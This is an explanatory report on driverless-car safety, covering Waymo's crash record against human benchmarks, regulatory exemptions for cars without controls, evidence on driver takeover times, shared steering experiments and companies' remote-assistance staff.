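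When a driverless car stops across the exit of a fire station, the car and everyone near it may be safe, but it endangers people waiting for help in a burning building some streets away. Designers can mark such exits on the car's map as no-stopping areas, but this doesn't help if the fault is in the computer that reads the map.

The fire station example also shows that the safety figures are incomplete. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but crash statistics don't include the delay when a stopped taxi holds up a fire engine for two minutes.

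### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. It counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. It bases the human benchmark on police reports and mileage from the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

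| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The approximate intervals use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

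The reductions vary by type of crash. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the benchmark predicts 404 crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. For crashes involving pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where the figures are 169 and 88. Even a driver careful enough to avoid hitting the car in front has less influence over the car behind.

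*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study also by Waymo, applied the same method to a shorter distance of 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

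Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines*, for IIHS in July. They read the written account of each crash that driverless-car companies had reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo had covered about 50 million miles in that time. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Allowing only for chance in the count of 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. This fits the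 uneven pattern in Waymo's own data.

### Objections to the human benchmark

In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures measure different kinds of crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

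Waymo raises the human injury crash rate in its comparison because it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 1,024 crashes to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

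Streetsblog USA argues more broadly that the human benchmark is far too low because it includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Old cars explain very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, included a comparison with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The study does not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

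These comparisons set driverless cars, which can call on remote staff for advice, against ordinary cars driven by people. They don't show whether removing the driver made the automated car safer. A direct test would compare the same automated car with and without an alert person at the wheel. The figures do show that the car performs well without one, so a human driver is not indispensable on city streets.

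### Deaths, freeways and rare events

Waymo's figures are now strong evidence of a reduction in serious injuries, even though they rest on only three crashes. If the true count were eight, because police reports were missing or injuries turned out worse than they first seemed, the reduction would still be 86 per cent.

Waymo itself considers its mileage too small to judge its record on deaths. Banks and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million crash-free miles, which corresponds, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, to a human rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have between two and three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, but would have roughly a 25 per cent chance of having one or none, so even a very good result could be luck. The human rate is also a poor comparison because it covers all kinds of road.

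Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But because people caused these crashes, the simulation can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

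The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and, in California, may no longer drive. It also includes hardly any driving in snow, because snow is rare in the five cities. Analysts also point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Rare failures across a whole fleet are the hardest to detect. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a new version were twice as dangerous as the last, its first few million miles would barely change the pooled crash rate.

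The record also covers only one company, Waymo. IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate of, for example, Zoox's cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies. That comparison doesn't require mileage, but a company's cars could still crash far too often even if their mix of crashes looked reassuring.

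### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

Zoox and Tesla have gone further than Waymo by removing the controls. A Zoox has four seats that face each other, and nobody aboard needs to look at the road. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

US vehicle safety standards assume a human driver. Companies generally may not sell a vehicle that violates any of them, but they can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. In August 2025, Zoox applied for exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The brake standard requires a pedal, which Zoox's vehicle lacks because the company never intends a person to drive it, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

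NHTSA decided that Zoox met the legal test because the standards would keep it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied with them. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The permission runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026). Zoox had offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that it can now charge for them wherever state and local authorities agree.

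Under the approval, Zoox can't sell the vehicles to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). The requirement to report stops would cover the taxi outside the fire station. NHTSA will also issue operating permissions that it can widen as the technology matures.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Roy that the vehicle's systems clearly exceed what the waived standards require, but that the agency still wants to be sure the automation will "operate appropriately". Those standards cover parts such as brakes and lamps. No federal standard sets how well the software must drive. NHTSA is just beginning to develop one through a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE body.

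Tesla did not ask for an exemption from federal safety standards for the Cybercab. It certified that the car meets every standard that applies, and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. One of the main questions in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without controls. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its reply contains no information.

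Both routes may soon be unnecessary. NHTSA has proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting, wipers and brakes, and plans more for mirrors, lights and controls. It expects that individual exemptions may no longer be needed once these changes are complete.

### Shneiderman's objection and what riders can still do

Shneiderman objected to removing the wheel and brake pedal because emergencies are unpredictable. A passenger in a Zoox at the crossroads could understand the officer perfectly but could do nothing in response.

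Supporters can reply that the controls would rarely help, because the passenger may be drunk, blind, asleep or twelve years old, and so unable to take over in traffic. A wheel that anyone can grab would also allow the needless interventions that made a human backup harmful in a reliable car. Supporters could also cite Shneiderman's own example of the lift, whose passengers only press a button. He would probably answer that a car, unlike a lift, may encounter police officers.

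Passengers still have some control. They choose the destination, and a Waymo rider can ask the car to pull over early. The software then finds a suitable place, so it controls where and when the car stops. This weak form of override requires no driving skill, so it suits someone who feels ill or smells burning, but it doesn't help someone who sees a lorry about to hit the car.

The objection is stronger for people outside the car. Waymo's current taxis are adapted from ordinary cars and still have a wheel and pedals, so a person who gets in could drive a stranded one off a railway crossing. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which does not rule out a device that staff could plug in. A firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a Cybercab would need that device on hand, or would have to wait for the company or a tow truck to move the car.

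## Whether drivers can take over in time

Removing a car's steering wheel takes away a safeguard only if someone could have used it. Most cars with automated driving still have a wheel and depend on the driver to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Since about 2000, researchers have measured how well drivers do this.

### The ironies of automation

The problem is older than self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants where operators monitor the automation and take over when something abnormal happens. Designers automate these plants because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are often difficult, and the operators no longer do the easier work that kept them in practice.

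Physical skills fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones overshot the setting and swung back and forth around it. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Similarly, an out-of-practice driver who takes the wheel might steer too far and then swerve back. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual.

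Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on very little information.

People cannot sustain the monitoring that should keep them informed. Experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators write a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

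She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or regular practice on a simulator. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it, as a steering system might do with a tyre that is slowly losing air. Operators of the most reliable plants might need the most training, because they would rarely have to step in.

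Not all of this applies equally to cars. The half-hour limit fits an empty motorway better than city traffic, where a driver has plenty to look at. Most drivers also learned in ordinary cars and still do much of their driving by hand. Bainbridge described a similar advantage in plants, where the people monitoring the automation had once done the work themselves. She pointed out that later generations would not have those skills. Car drivers are less well trained than plant operators, however, since few ever practise a takeover.

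### Failures with and without a warning

A Level 2 driver has to notice a failure unprompted, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading and rely on a takeover request.

To rescue the car, a driver must notice the failure, act before it causes harm and choose the right action. Suppose drivers notice 80 per cent of failures, act in time on 90 per cent of those, and choose the right action in 90 per cent of the cases where they act in time. They then rescue the car in about 65 per cent of failures, the share *d* in the backup formula.

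A takeover request could raise the share of failures that drivers notice to nearly 100 per cent, and the share rescued to about 81 per cent. But the car can issue a request only for a failure that it detects. If a driver who is reading notices 20 per cent of the other failures, the share of those rescued falls to 16 per cent. Level 3 therefore helps with the failures that the car can detect, but makes the rest more dangerous than they would be for a driver who was watching the road.

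### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the start of the dangerous event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this spread depends on what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest study, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used about 20 seconds of it.

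Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
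| Looking at something that the driver doesn't have to hold | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request by sound, instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound are based on five studies or fewer. Having more time had the largest effect in the other direction, but a slow takeover is not always a bad one, because drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel.

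Age made no consistent difference to takeover times, although older people generally react more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these times depend more on how quickly drivers think they need to act than on how quickly they can act. Older drivers may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when there is no hurry.

### Why the average is too reassuring

A range of group averages doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the ones most likely to crash. In the studies, groups with longer average times also had more widely spread times, with a correlation of 0.82. In a hypothetical example, a group averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If its times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 50 would need more than 7 seconds, and about one in 370 would need more than 10. A large fleet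 might make thousands of takeover requests a day, so even delays this rare could happen daily. The calculation doesn't include drivers who are asleep.

The published averages are probably too short for other reasons. They leave out people who never responded. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised, whereas a real driver may get a first request after months of trouble-free trips. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. This could make the averages too long, because people who know they cannot be hurt may feel less need to hurry.

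The evidence is thinnest for failures without a warning. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions with no takeover request. In otherwise similar conditions, Level 2 drivers took over in an estimated 1.62 seconds and Level 3 drivers in 2.15. But these times cover only drivers who responded, and the main danger at Level 2 is that the driver doesn't notice the failure at all.

### From seconds to metres

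A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers 33 metres every second. The table also gives distances at 60 kilometres per hour, the top speed of BMW's Level 3 system.

| Takeover time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s (shortest group average) | 12 m | 23 m |
| 2.72 s (mean of the averages) | 45 m | 91 m |
| 7 s | 117 m | 233 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 333 m |
| 19.79 s (longest group average) | 330 m | 660 m |

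The driver still has to deal with the danger after covering this distance. Stopping from speed *v* with steady deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*). With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 20 metres from 60 kilometres per hour and 79 metres from 120. Including the distance covered during an average takeover time, the driver needs about 65 metres to stop from 60 kilometres per hour and 170 metres from 120.

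Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. One judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues don't set a safe figure themselves, because they cannot tell from their data how often the slowest drivers would crash. They would prefer that engineers give drivers more time, using sensors that detect problems further ahead or messages from other vehicles. To give a 10-second warning at 120 kilometres per hour, the car must recognise a problem a third of a kilometre away. At 60 kilometres per hour the distance is half that, which makes the warning much easier to give.

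### What happens after the first touch

Researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first measurable response. In many experiments, turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way counted as a response. A driver can do either before understanding what is happening. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, with violent braking or steering.

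*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured the next part of the takeover in 38 licensed drivers, aged 28 on average. They sat in a simulated car that did all the steering and speed control until a voice asked them to take over because of a hazard ahead. The hazard was either a pedestrian who had stepped into the road and stopped, or a stopped or crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the request, the drivers had been doing nothing else, holding a conversation, or doing a memory task in which they compared what they heard with what they had heard two items earlier. Each driver met both hazards under all three conditions.

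Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first action until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds when the hazard was a pedestrian and 8.6 seconds when it was a blocked lane. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed how long the manoeuvre took.

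These times are in addition to the takeover times in the 129 studies. They depend partly on the scene, because a careful driver may reasonably take longer to get past a person than past a parked wreck. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, too infrequently to capture a sudden jerk of the wheel. Like the earlier studies, the analysis left out trials in which the driver never took control.

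The result doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because both tasks used the ears and left the eyes and hands free. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant delay from listening or thinking, but they found a delay from looking at something else and a larger one from holding a device. The newer experiment also shows that a driver ready for one hazard may not be ready for another, so designers cannot use a single figure for takeover time to decide how much warning to give.

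### The Florida crash of May 2016

The Tesla driver who died under a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, had time to act. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) puts the car's speed at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a road with a 65 mph limit. The car came over a slight crest about 345 metres from the point of impact, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

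That is almost four times the average takeover time. The Tesla driver had less time than this to recognise the danger, because a witness saw the car come over the crest before the lorry began its turn. Even so, the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash. The Tesla driver did not brake or steer. His last action had been to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour, nearly two minutes earlier.

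Investigators found no sign that he was tired or had been drinking, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. They could not establish what he was looking at.

Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel, and their weight alone was enough to register. If it detected nothing for a while, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. On this trip the message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times. The louder chime never sounded because he touched the wheel before it was due. Between warnings, he could go nearly six minutes without the system detecting his hands.

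He had therefore met the system's requirements throughout the trip, much as Bainbridge's operators could keep a log without taking in the numbers. The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the lorry driver failed to give way and the car's driver was inattentive, having relied too much on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long and use Autopilot in ways the company warned against. According to the manual, the steering feature was for roads with entry and exit ramps, but he could switch it on where other traffic could cross.

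Tesla shortened the intervals that September. Above 45 miles per hour, the first warning came after three minutes if there was a vehicle ahead and after two if there was not. A driver who received three sets of warnings lost the steering feature for an hour or until the next restart. Two minutes is still a long time, since a car going 74 miles per hour travels about 2.5 miles in that time.

The crash shows that a long view of the road and a working brake pedal may not be enough for a driver to take over in time, although one crash cannot show how often drivers fail to notice danger. It also shows that takeover times measured in people who were expecting something to happen may have little to do with what happens at Level 2.

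### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

In July 2024 IIHS reported little evidence that cars with partial automation crash less often than cars without it. They should crash less often if supervised automation works as intended, with the car doing the steady work and an alert driver catching its mistakes. Michigan Public's *There's no safety benefit to partial automation driving systems* (2024) stated the finding more strongly, but a study can fail to detect a benefit that exists. The finding also doesn't mean that partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents.

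There was some reason to expect a benefit, because IIHS links adaptive cruise control with longer gaps to the car in front and fewer lane changes. Drivers who stop paying attention may offset these gains. Another possible explanation is that partial automation would mostly prevent rear-end crashes and lane drift, which simpler emergency systems already help to prevent. The claims data do not show which explanation is right, and the systems have changed a good deal since 2024.

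### Whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive

Car makers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive by monitoring them. Measuring force on the steering wheel shows whether the driver's hands are on it. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better because it can detect when the driver is looking at a phone, but it may not detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

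There is still little evidence that monitoring drivers prevents crashes. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims for Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years. Adding an alert meant to detect tired or distracted drivers did not reduce claims further. This is only weak evidence against monitoring in general. The alert starts working after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 miles per hour, so it would have missed most short trips, and it may not work where lane markings are unclear. It also warned people who were driving the car themselves, whereas a monitor in a Level 2 car has to keep people alert when they have little to do.

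Some researchers hope to measure readiness more directly, from the driver's heart, skin or brain. Azimi and colleagues recorded all three. Drivers who had been doing a memory task rated the takeover as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than drivers with no task did, and thought they had performed better. The researchers had predicted that both the memory task and a conversation would make takeovers feel more demanding. During both tasks, drivers also had fewer sudden changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a common sign of arousal. Perhaps a little mental work kept people from getting bored, but the study wasn't set up to test that. A monitor that treated mental work as a sign of unreadiness might have warned the drivers who found the takeover less demanding.

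Even a perfect monitor would only detect that the driver isn't ready. The car must then get the driver's attention back, slow down or stop, all of which take time. Monitoring is most useful if it detects the lapse well before the system fails.

### Leaving the person to drive

Designers can avoid the takeover by having the person drive all the time and the machine step in when a crash is near. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and so do Toyota's Guardian research project and the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of a dive.

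Such a car soon leaves its lane if nobody steers, so the driver has a reason to keep watching the road and also stays in practice. The machine handles what people do worst, reacting within a fraction of a second. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

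Emergency braking has a better record in insurance claims than partial automation. In the Mazda study, cars with front emergency braking alone had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 per cent fewer for injuries to other people. The largest package of features also included adaptive cruise control and a system that steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane. Cars with that package had 39 per cent fewer property damage claims and 21 per cent fewer injury claims, although the reduction in injury claims could be due to chance.

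IIHS notes that the larger packages came on newer cars with improved versions of the older features, so the extra features do not account for the whole gain. Much of the gain came from rear emergency braking, which prevents low-speed collisions in car parks. The figures are therefore better evidence about minor damage than about deaths. Guardian, as a research project, has no comparable record.

The system can also fail to detect the danger. The Tesla in Florida had emergency braking, but its makers had designed it to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it did not respond to a trailer crossing the road. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers and found that none had designed systems for cars up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic. This limitation matters less when a person is already driving, because the emergency system is a backup for the driver's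 mistakes and the driver is not relying on it to brake.

This arrangement lacks much of what people buy automation for. The driver still has to drive throughout a long motorway trip, and people who cannot drive get no benefit.

### Sharing the wheel

Shared control is a compromise between driving and supervising. In its haptic form, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can yield to it or push against it. Under traded control, the driver and the automation take turns controlling the car.

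*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back.

Participants drove about 1.4 kilometres along a country road with one lane in each direction. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour, and they had no pedals. Because the other traffic moved at 40 kilometres per hour, they repeatedly had to overtake by pulling into the opposite lane, where there was oncoming traffic. Each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order.

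On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision with them. It gave no warning, so the driver had to notice and correct the steering. In the shared mode, the driver and the automation kept steering together. In the traded mode, a light force on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation began to take it back once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

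George and colleagues had predicted eight differences in behaviour, and found four of them.

| Measure | Result with shared control | Size of the difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | More | 1.37 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |

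They found no clear difference in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other, how often the driver reversed the steering, how smoothly the car moved, or how far it strayed from its programmed path.

The two largest differences arise partly because the two modes defined the start of a reaction or an intervention differently. In the shared mode, it began when driver and automation started to push against each other, while in the traded mode it began when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off. The time to collision is a fairer comparison because it means the same thing in both modes. It also favoured shared control, but the difference was small, and with eight tests on 24 people, a result that strong could easily be due to chance.

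After each drive, participants rated the experience from 1 to 10. With shared steering, they tended to feel more in control, understand the car better, and trust it more than in the traded mode, though the researchers treat these ratings as exploratory. Participants felt responsible in both modes. Several disliked having the wheel push against them, and some complained about abrupt changes of control in the traded mode.

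Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who reacted later to the failure tended to report having more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make people more aware of having acted. Whatever the cause, participants' sense of control was a poor guide to how quickly they had reacted. Their sense that the car understood them was also a poor guide to whether it did. This feeling was stronger when the wheel resisted them less, although the car was following a recorded path and had no information about what they wanted.

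Takeovers were harder in the experiment than in a good commercial system because the traded mode was cruder, with no takeover requests or warning sounds. But they were also easier in one respect, because participants had little chance to become bored or complacent. They knew that the automation might cause a collision, experienced a failure on every automated drive, and spent only about 14 minutes on the experimental drives, not counting practice. A longer study would be needed to tell whether shared control does even better on long trips, because the driver's hands stay on the wheel, or whether drivers learn to rest their hands there and let the car steer.

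Shared control also leaves open whether the driver or the automation should prevail when they disagree. In this experiment the driver was always right, because the automation was about to hit somebody. But if the car had detected a motorcyclist in the driver's blind spot, the steering force that participants disliked could have prevented a crash. Making the wheel always easy to override would remove that protection, while making it resist strongly could stop drivers from correcting the automation's mistakes.

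### A working wheel and a ready driver

The results weaken the claim that people must be able to take control at all times, at least where that means keeping a wheel and pedals in the car. Those controls provide two of the five things a working override needs: an independent path and the authority to act. The driver also needs information, time and skill, and automation tends to erode all three. For the same reason, having a person in the driver's seat doesn't by itself establish meaningful human control.

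Banks, Shaw and Large concluded from the Florida crash that the driver must stay in the loop throughout. The evidence supports their concern, since a driver who has stopped watching may not take over in time. It gives less support to asking people to supervise a car that almost never needs them. Telling people to pay attention does not extend the half-hour limit, and seven dashboard messages did not keep the Florida driver attentive. If the driver has to stay in the loop, the design must give them something to do, as shared steering and emergency braking do.

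A Level 3 car doesn't require the driver's continuous attention, but its designer must be able to guarantee enough warning for even a slow driver who has never taken over before. This is easier at lower speeds, and when the car can stop safely by itself if nobody responds. However, the better the car can stop by itself, the less it depends on the driver to take over.

The value of a standing override also depends on what the car does until the driver steps in. If the car has stopped at the red light at the crossroads and the driver looks up ten seconds after the officer starts waving, the driver can press the accelerator and has lost only ten seconds. On a motorway at 120 kilometres per hour, a driver who looks up ten seconds late has travelled another third of a kilometre and may already have hit something.

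## Whether remote staff can handle what driverless cars cannot

A driverless car has no driver, but its software can send a question to a person in an office, perhaps on another continent. Remote staff avoid some of the problems of a driver who has been reading and must suddenly take over. They stay in practice because they handle difficult situations all day, and the car is often stopped while they think. Whether they can keep the car under human control depends on what they can see, how quickly they answer, and whether the car must follow their suggestions.

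In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff, and their replies are unusually detailed. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who tell human lorry drivers about a road closure. Markey's office drew on all seven replies for its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

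### From the car's question to its next move

Motional, which develops driverless taxis, described in its reply what happens when a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area:

1. The software recognises that something is unusual and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with an account of the situation and a plan of its own.
3. An agent, who can use the car's outside cameras, approves the plan or suggests another. The agent might propose two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked lane.
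4. The software checks the surroundings again at the moment of moving. If there is an object in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested.
5. If no remote answer solves the problem, the car remains stopped, and Motional may send somebody to it.

Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could carry on without help. Each request goes to an available agent with the right training, who answers it and can then take a request from any other car. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to how to get round an obstacle. Agents take seconds to answer on average, and Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the great majority of its questions before an agent replies.

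The car can also reject an answer. In one example Waymo gives, an agent suggested a path, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Under this arrangement, a person gets involved only when the software sends a request. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars for problems, so they cannot catch a mistake that the software has not detected. The stricter view of human control is mostly about such mistakes.

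### Advice and driving

In remote assistance, a person answers the car's question or suggests a path, and the car still does the driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly. The table shows what the companies told Markey and his staff. The delays are the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and office, and don't include the time a person needs to think.

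| Company | Can staff drive the car? | One-way delay | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the office, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool that it has never used on the road | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
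| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla's operators may take direct control only as a last resort, and only once the car has stopped. The company wants to move badly placed cars without waiting for a firefighter or an employee to reach them. That would be especially useful for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Waymo's tool has a similar purpose. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can make it move slowly forward at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane.

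The low speed limits make sense because of the delay. Suppose the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return. In that half second, the car moves about 2 metres at 10 miles per hour and 13 metres at 60 miles per hour, not counting the operator's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous.

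Remote driving also creates a security problem. Aurora argues that nobody outside the company can steer its lorries remotely, because its own staff have no way to do so. Tesla protects its connection with encryption and hardware-based log-ins, but an intruder who got past them would have access to remote driving controls, which Aurora's lorries lack.

### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software resolves most of them on its own.

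On 17 February 2026, the company reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to supervise each car as a Level 2 driver should.

These figures put only a loose limit on how often the cars need an answer. Waymo's fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles every hour. If each answer took an agent 30 seconds, which is a guess, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate must be lower, but it could be one answer every ten miles or one every thousand.

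About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, through outside contractors. These agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that no other company has such a policy, and that foreign road rules are likely to differ from American ones. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars drive, and that a senior team based entirely in the United States handles crashes and other complex events.

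The senator's staff also object to the longer delay when agents work abroad. This argument is weak when the car has stopped, because an extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. If the scene changes during those seconds, the main protection is the check the software makes before moving the car. The staff acknowledge that neither research nor any federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

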